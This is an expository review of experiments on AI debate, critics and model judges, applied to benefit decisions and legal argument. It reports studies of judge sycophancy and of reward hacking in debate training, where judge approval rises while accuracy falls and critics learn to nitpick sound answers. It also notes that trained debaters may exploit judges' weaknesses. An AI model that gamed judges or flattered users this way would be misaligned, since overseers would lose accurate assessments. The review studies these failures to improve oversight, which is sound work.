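In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had firm opinions, whereas most participants in the earlier experiments had probably never thought much about supersonic aviation policy. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued using reference sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds.

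| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Each protocol had 448 sessions, and most people took part in several. Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15 points in the mainstream group, but about half of that gap exists because the consultants made that group less accurate. Among sceptics, the gap was under 5 points and could be due to chance. The evidence that prior beliefs change how much better debate is than consultancy is also inconclusive.

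Consultancy made people worse at judging how much they knew. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the correct answer. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

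GPT-4o judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the participants, reaching up to 78.5% with debate. GPT-4o without an assigned personality scored 69.8%. It's not clear why imitating a person with mistaken beliefs should make a model more accurate, and it didn't in the later study by Carro and colleagues.

### What a reply does to an objection

Both studies give enough detail to separate the people whom the arguments corrected from those whom they misled. The debate figures for Carro and colleagues cover all 324 people who read one:

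| Study and protocol | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| The same, only where the consultant disagreed with the judge | 62 of 83 (75%) | 71 of 140 (51%) |

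Debate's advantage over consultancy was that it misled far fewer of the people who had started out right. It did not correct a larger share of the mistaken people in either study.

The last row is the most relevant to critics, because a consultant who disagrees with the judge is much like a critic who objects to a decision. Three quarters of the judges changed their minds when such a consultant was right, and half did when the consultant was wrong. In a debate, where the judge hears the same kind of objection along with a reply, these figures fall to 45% and 15%.

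The reply weakened true objections as well as false ones. If the judge's first answer is treated as the decision under review, d′ is about 0.65 for the objection alone and 0.90 for the objection with a reply, a difference that could be chance. The reply clearly made judges less ready to change their minds, which is helpful when a critic often objects to sound decisions and harmful when the critic is usually right. The consultants in these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, and a good critic should be wrong much less often.

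### A debate about Marla's domicile

A debate over an application error might go like this:

| Side | Argument | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | Marla came for a two-year course and took a six-month lease, so her stay is temporary. | Both facts are in the question. |
| Colorado | The rule asks whether she plans to leave, and if she drops out she will "look for work, hopefully in Denver". | The rule and the quotation are both on the page. |
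| Montana | Finishing the course is a definite event, and afterwards she may take a job in Montana. | The facts do mention Montana as a possibility. |
| Colorado | She may also take one in Denver. Acari had already decided to go to New York, and Marla has decided nothing. | The textbook example confirms the contrast. |

Neither side has misstated the facts or added new ones, but the debate has narrowed the dispute. The lease no longer matters, and the reviewer only has to decide whether a move Marla might make counts as an intent to leave.

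That is still a judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that methods such as debate assume a person can judge each small question clearly and correctly, although experts may disagree about some of them. Breaking up the problem still helps if the small questions are easier than the original one. Here the remaining question is easier, because the rule uses the word "indefinitely" and Acari's case provides an example of a definite plan. If a dispute narrowed to a term such as "reasonable care", the remaining question might be no easier for the reviewer than the original.

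The scores of 84% and 88% from the hidden-text experiments shouldn't carry over to a case like this, because the judges in those experiments were learning what the story said. The protection against false objections is more likely to carry over, because a reviewer who has just read that the lease makes Marla's stay temporary may not think of the rebuttal, even though everything needed for it is on the page. The experiment in which GPT-3.5 argued for both answers also supports this conclusion.

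Preconceptions, such as the idea that a two-year course is only a temporary stay, will probably matter here too. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the debates judges got wrong, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, even though the judges began with no strong opinion about the answer. In the later study, most people who began with a mistaken general belief were still wrong after reading a debate.

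The Colorado side may also have the weaker advocate. Michael and colleagues note that unequal lawyers are a standard complaint about adversarial trials, and that using the same model on both sides could remove the inequality. But *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that a model argues more persuasively for what it believes, and many of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested believe the answer is Montana. In Khan and colleagues' debates, weak arguments from the correct side were the most common cause of human judges' mistakes. A developer could check for this imbalance by asking the model for its own answer before assigning sides.

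The gains in overall accuracy are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on how often people are wrong to begin with. The judges in both recent studies started out right between about half and two thirds of the time. If debates kept correcting and misleading people at the rates in the table, they would lower accuracy once reviewers were right more than about 69% of the time by Carro and colleagues' figures, or 75% by Rahman and colleagues'. Competent reviewers would presumably be harder to mislead, so the true threshold may be higher. But if a benefits office where nine decisions in ten are sound debated all of them, it would have to produce a case against every sound decision. It might do better to debate only the decisions that a reviewer or a critic already doubts.

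## Debate and legal argument before model judges

A benefits office that used debate to check every doubtful decision would need a judge for each debate, and a model is much cheaper than a lawyer. Model judges also let researchers run thousands of debates. Early results were mixed. In 2024 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had weak models judge stronger debaters on mathematics, coding and logic, and found only small gains over consultancy when the judge could see all the material. Most of the larger models that judged Carro and colleagues' debates also benefited little. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried to find out why debate works in some cases and not others.

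### A critic that is free to agree

In this version of debate, one model, the proposer, answers a question, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the answer. They argue for two rounds, and a weaker model then decides whether the answer is right. Neither debater has to defend an assigned side, and the judge can see the whole problem. The comparison was with open consultancy, which uses the same proposer but no critic.

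The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids how one grid turns into the other. An answer is right if the program passes hidden tests or the puzzle solution matches a hidden grid.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Their error counts also yield approximate detection and false alarm rates:

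| Debaters → judge | Task | Wrong answers caught, consultancy → debate | Right answers rejected, consultancy → debate | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 39% → 67% | 5% → 5% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 51% → 78% | 1% → 0% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 30% → 53% | 4% → 1% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 58% → 58% | 7% → 5% | +1.4 |
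| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 62% → 57% | 16% → 12% | −0.2 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, but the last two changes could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, which the researchers consider the safer estimate.

In the successful pairings, judges improved mainly by endorsing fewer wrong answers. Wrong endorsements fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points as a share of all answers, and judges rejected no more right answers than before. For the larger Qwen models, d′, a measure of how well a judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 1.4 to 2.1, so the improvement did not come only from a greater tendency to reject answers.

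On the puzzles, a one-sided explanation led the judge to accept more answers, both right and wrong. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answers, it rejected 25 of the 72 right ones and accepted 19 of the 47 wrong ones. After reading the proposer's defence, it rejected only 3 right answers but accepted 33 wrong ones. With a critic in the debate, it rejected 1 right answer and accepted 22 wrong ones.

### When an objection is any use to the judge

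Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better at classifying answers as right or wrong than the judge is when it sees only the answer. The judge must also check the critic's claims rather than treat them as testimony to summarise.

A critic can fail to help a judge even when checking is easier than solving, which is the usual argument for using critics. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them. But in the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better at checking than the judge, so it didn't help.

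One programming problem shows how a judge can use an objection. The task was to build a tree of *n* points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. (A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it.) The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem, added one trivial case and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge checked the minimum itself, then tried three points with a total of 3, which the program should have rejected because the smallest possible total for three points is 5.

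The gpt-oss judge failed to use an equally useful objection. The critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer for an input of zero, although it misstated the output. The judge wrote out a table in which the program had a special case for zero, which it doesn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, judges did so at least 88% of the time in both full debate and consultancy. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of the sampled consultancies but only 31% of the debates. Nobody compared Claude's labels with a person's, though labeling errors are unlikely to explain a drop that large. A harder problem is that both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either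 failure alone would have stopped debate from working.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a threshold of capability that the judge must reach before debate helps. But when they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The two judges scored about the same after a debate, but without a critic the stronger judge did much better than the weaker one. An office that uses its best model as the judge may therefore gain little from debate.

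In each pairing, the critic and judge also came from the same model family. Unrelated models might share fewer mistakes, which would give the critic more to add.

### One objection is usually enough

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. With the Claude models, skipping the rebuttals cut the cost from about $1.55 per puzzle to $0.76. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant who answered independently did not reliably improve scores, so the benefit of debate did not come simply from more text.

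This seems to conflict with the experiments on people, in which a reply protected them from false objections. The results probably differ because these critics could agree, while consultants in the human experiments often had to argue for a wrong answer. When the critics did object, they were usually right (97% of the time for Gemini, 92% for Claude and 85% for the larger Qwen model), so there were few false objections for a reply to correct.

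Those figures depend on the share of answers that were wrong, which was between a quarter and two fifths. If only one answer in ten were wrong, the Qwen critic's objections would be right about 63% of the time, and replies might become worthwhile again.

Most of the false objections to code came with a plausible but mistaken walk-through of the program. In one, the critic skipped a line that reduces a counter and concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated its walk-through. False objections to puzzles were much rarer, and the researchers think this is because each puzzle comes with several worked examples that would contradict an invented rule. Applying a legal rule is probably closer to code in this respect, since Marla's case offers only one contrasting example.

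Critics that missed an error had usually accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer against it. Similarly, a critic that accepted that "indefinitely" means "forever" would find nothing wrong with the Montana answer.

### Tasks with two readings

The same researchers had earlier run debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, where debate made the judges less accurate on wrong answers. Judges endorsed wrong answers 90% of the time with debate and 30% of the time when they saw only the answer. The researchers blame the tasks. A mostly automated review found that 552 of the 1,140 had ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series covering the days between two dates, both "inclusive". That gives ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the hidden test required nine, so the debaters and judge could all reason well and still be marked wrong.

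The researchers rewrote the faulty tasks and used other collections for their main experiment. A developer can rewrite or replace a programming exercise, but a benefits officer has to apply the statute as it stands, including any open-textured words.

Elasky and colleagues call the link with the critic's advantage a hypothesis supported by five pairings. They note that because the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, they can't fully separate this advantage from general ability. They tested only tasks with checkable answers, so it is still unknown whether debate helps in the same way on other tasks.

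### Fifteen cases that divided the courts

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied legal questions with no answer key. They chose 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, which they took as evidence that competent lawyers can disagree about the case.

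GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, and each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then drew 1,200 contests at random, each between two different advocates. They gave all of these contests to 20 judge set-ups, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.1. Each judge read the facts, the legal question and the two arguments, and named a winner.

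Since chance decided which advocate took which side, a judge that looked only at the merits would let each advocate win about half its contests. Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from that:

persuadability = |wins for advocate 1 − wins for advocate 2| ÷ (2 × number of contests)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25. The judges' average scores across all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won roughly 58% to 70% of contests on average. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the more successful advocate won between 63% and just over 90%, depending on the judge.

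The low end of the average overstates the problem because the formula counts an imbalance in either direction. With about 100 contests per pair, even a judge that ignored the advocates would score about 0.04 by chance. The upper figures are far too large to be due to chance.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a judge decides independently. GPT-5-nano, with its reasoning set to the minimum, had one of the lowest scores. Yet when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments in the contests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, the model changed 58% of its verdicts, so it was apparently close to guessing. The other judges changed between 11% and 38%.

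Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suttle and Lillis also had the judges decide each case repeatedly without any arguments. Those results suggest that two runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro would differ on 8% to 15% of cases, so the 11% of its verdicts that changed when the arguments were swapped may reflect ordinary inconsistency. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, would differ on at most 6% of cases, but swapping the order changed 18% of its verdicts. A fairer baseline would repeat the same arguments in the same order, since a judge's verdicts may vary more when it has read good arguments for both sides.

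Another of their tests resembles a critic objecting to a decision. Each model decided a case without arguments and then read GPT-5.1's argument for the other side. That same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides 11% of the time when the prompt didn't mention its first decision, and 55% of the time when the argument came as a user's reply to that decision. The GPT-5.1 judge set to medium reasoning switched less often when the argument came as a reply, 11% of the time compared with 17%. Many of the smaller models switched in most cases under both conditions.

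Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. A developer could reduce this risk by sending the critic's objection to a copy of the judge that hasn't yet given an answer.

### The better application or the better advocate?

A judge that favours GPT-5.1 may be responding to better legal reasoning or only to better writing. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had the same model argue against itself and gave one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If content affects the judge's decision, that copy should win more often. It did in all eight comparisons, but mostly by small margins, winning between 51% and 68% of the contests. The effect was clearer for the weaker advocate, GPT-4o.

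The judges did respond to content. But the gaps between the four advocates barely narrowed when all of them received the real arguments, so knowing the main legal points can't explain most of GPT-5.1's advantage. It may have been better at connecting those points with the facts, which a good application requires, or it may just have written more persuasively.

Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their ratings are a weak standard for evaluating model judges.

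Some judges' decisions also varied with the number of arguments each side made. With the four Qwen set-ups, the side with more arguments won 55% to 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side with fewer. Padding a list of objections could therefore make a critic more persuasive to one judge and less persuasive to another.

Arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This resembles the preference for rigid judgments that Tu and colleagues found in commercial models, but it could arise without any bias in the judges, because advocates may turn to a rule's purpose when its wording is against them and they are already more likely to lose.

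The study doesn't show whether good advocates led the judges to better applications, because nobody can say which verdict was right in a case that divided an appeal court. Disputes at that level are presumably often about what the law means as well as how it fits the facts. A similar experiment with textbook questions like Marla's, in which the stronger advocate sometimes had to defend Montana, would be more informative. Still, a claimant with a poor representative has reason to worry about a judge that rules for the stronger advocate 70% of the time, whichever side that advocate is on.

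### Lawyers that practise on invented cases

If better arguments improve verdicts, training the advocates might help. *ASP2LJ* (2025) describes a system that does this for Chinese law. GPT-4o invents cases from randomly chosen articles of law, and two copies of a small model, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, argue them as opposing lawyers over three rounds. GPT-4o marks each speech out of 15 for its use of legal sources, its logic and the depth of its analysis. The researchers then train the small model to prefer its best speeches to its worst. In a real case, the trained models argue first, and a judge model then reads their arguments along with similar cases and articles retrieved by the system.

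The researchers tested the system on 120 rare cases and then removed parts of it:

| Version | Charge correct | Prison term correct | Articles of law (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.0% | 16.1% | 12.7 |
| Lawyers without the training | 82.3% | 14.6% | 11.4 |
| No argument between lawyers | 79.8% | 13.5% | 11.0 |
| No retrieval of cases and articles | 77.9% | 13.0% | 9.4 |

Letting the judge hear arguments raised the share of correct charges by 2.5 points, and training the lawyers added another 2.7. The gain from training amounts to about three cases at most, so it could easily be luck. In a separate test on 60 cases, the judge chose articles best when GPT-4o wrote the arguments (an F1 of 37, compared with 34 for the small model and 30 with no arguments), so stronger advocates may help the judge somewhat.

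Although it uses a small model, the full system slightly beat plain GPT-4 on charges for the rare cases, by 85.0% to 83.5%. GPT-4 did far better on prison terms, with 43.9% correct. A prison term depends on details such as amounts and mitigating factors, and the lawyers' arguments did little to help the small model with these.

The training also has a gap because the invented cases have no correct outcome. The lawyer models learn to produce speeches that GPT-4o rates highly, whether or not those speeches lead to the right verdict. LexGuard, by contrast, had a solver to test its advocates' claims.

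### Training models through debate

Debate can also supply the rewards for training a model to give better answers. This risks reward hacking, in which the model learns to win the judge's approval without being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents it. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, and used the correct answers only to measure progress. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as the critic, which was rewarded with whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost.

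Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. This gain is modest, but the critic had a more important effect later in training, when it kept accuracy near its peak. Without it, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Legal decisions often have no answer key, so a developer might not notice this decline in time to stop training.

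A rebuttal helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. It made no difference with the ordinary judge, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

In one version, the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it earned rewards only when the solver lost. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped, but others were nitpicks about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. A critic for benefit decisions trained on the same rewards would probably object to sound decisions too.

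Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant objecting or agreeing. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately. Recognizing a wrong decision seems to be easier than convincing a weaker judge that it is wrong.

Other results on training are mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained, but found no such gain from training consultants. Kenton and colleagues report that in mathematics debates much like their own, run by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver became more accurate but reward hacking got worse. They suspect that the problems were too easy, since the model had nearly mastered them before training and Wells and colleagues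 had to restrict its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

Trained debaters can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and Kenton and colleagues expect them to do so unless something restrains them. They limited critiques to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They also warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when a question has no objectively correct answer.

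*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that a few wrong verdicts by the judge during training can lead to a large error in what a model learns. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, nine of 20 set-ups changed more than a quarter of their verdicts when the two sides swapped places. Training on legal debates would therefore need more consistent judges than many of those they tested.
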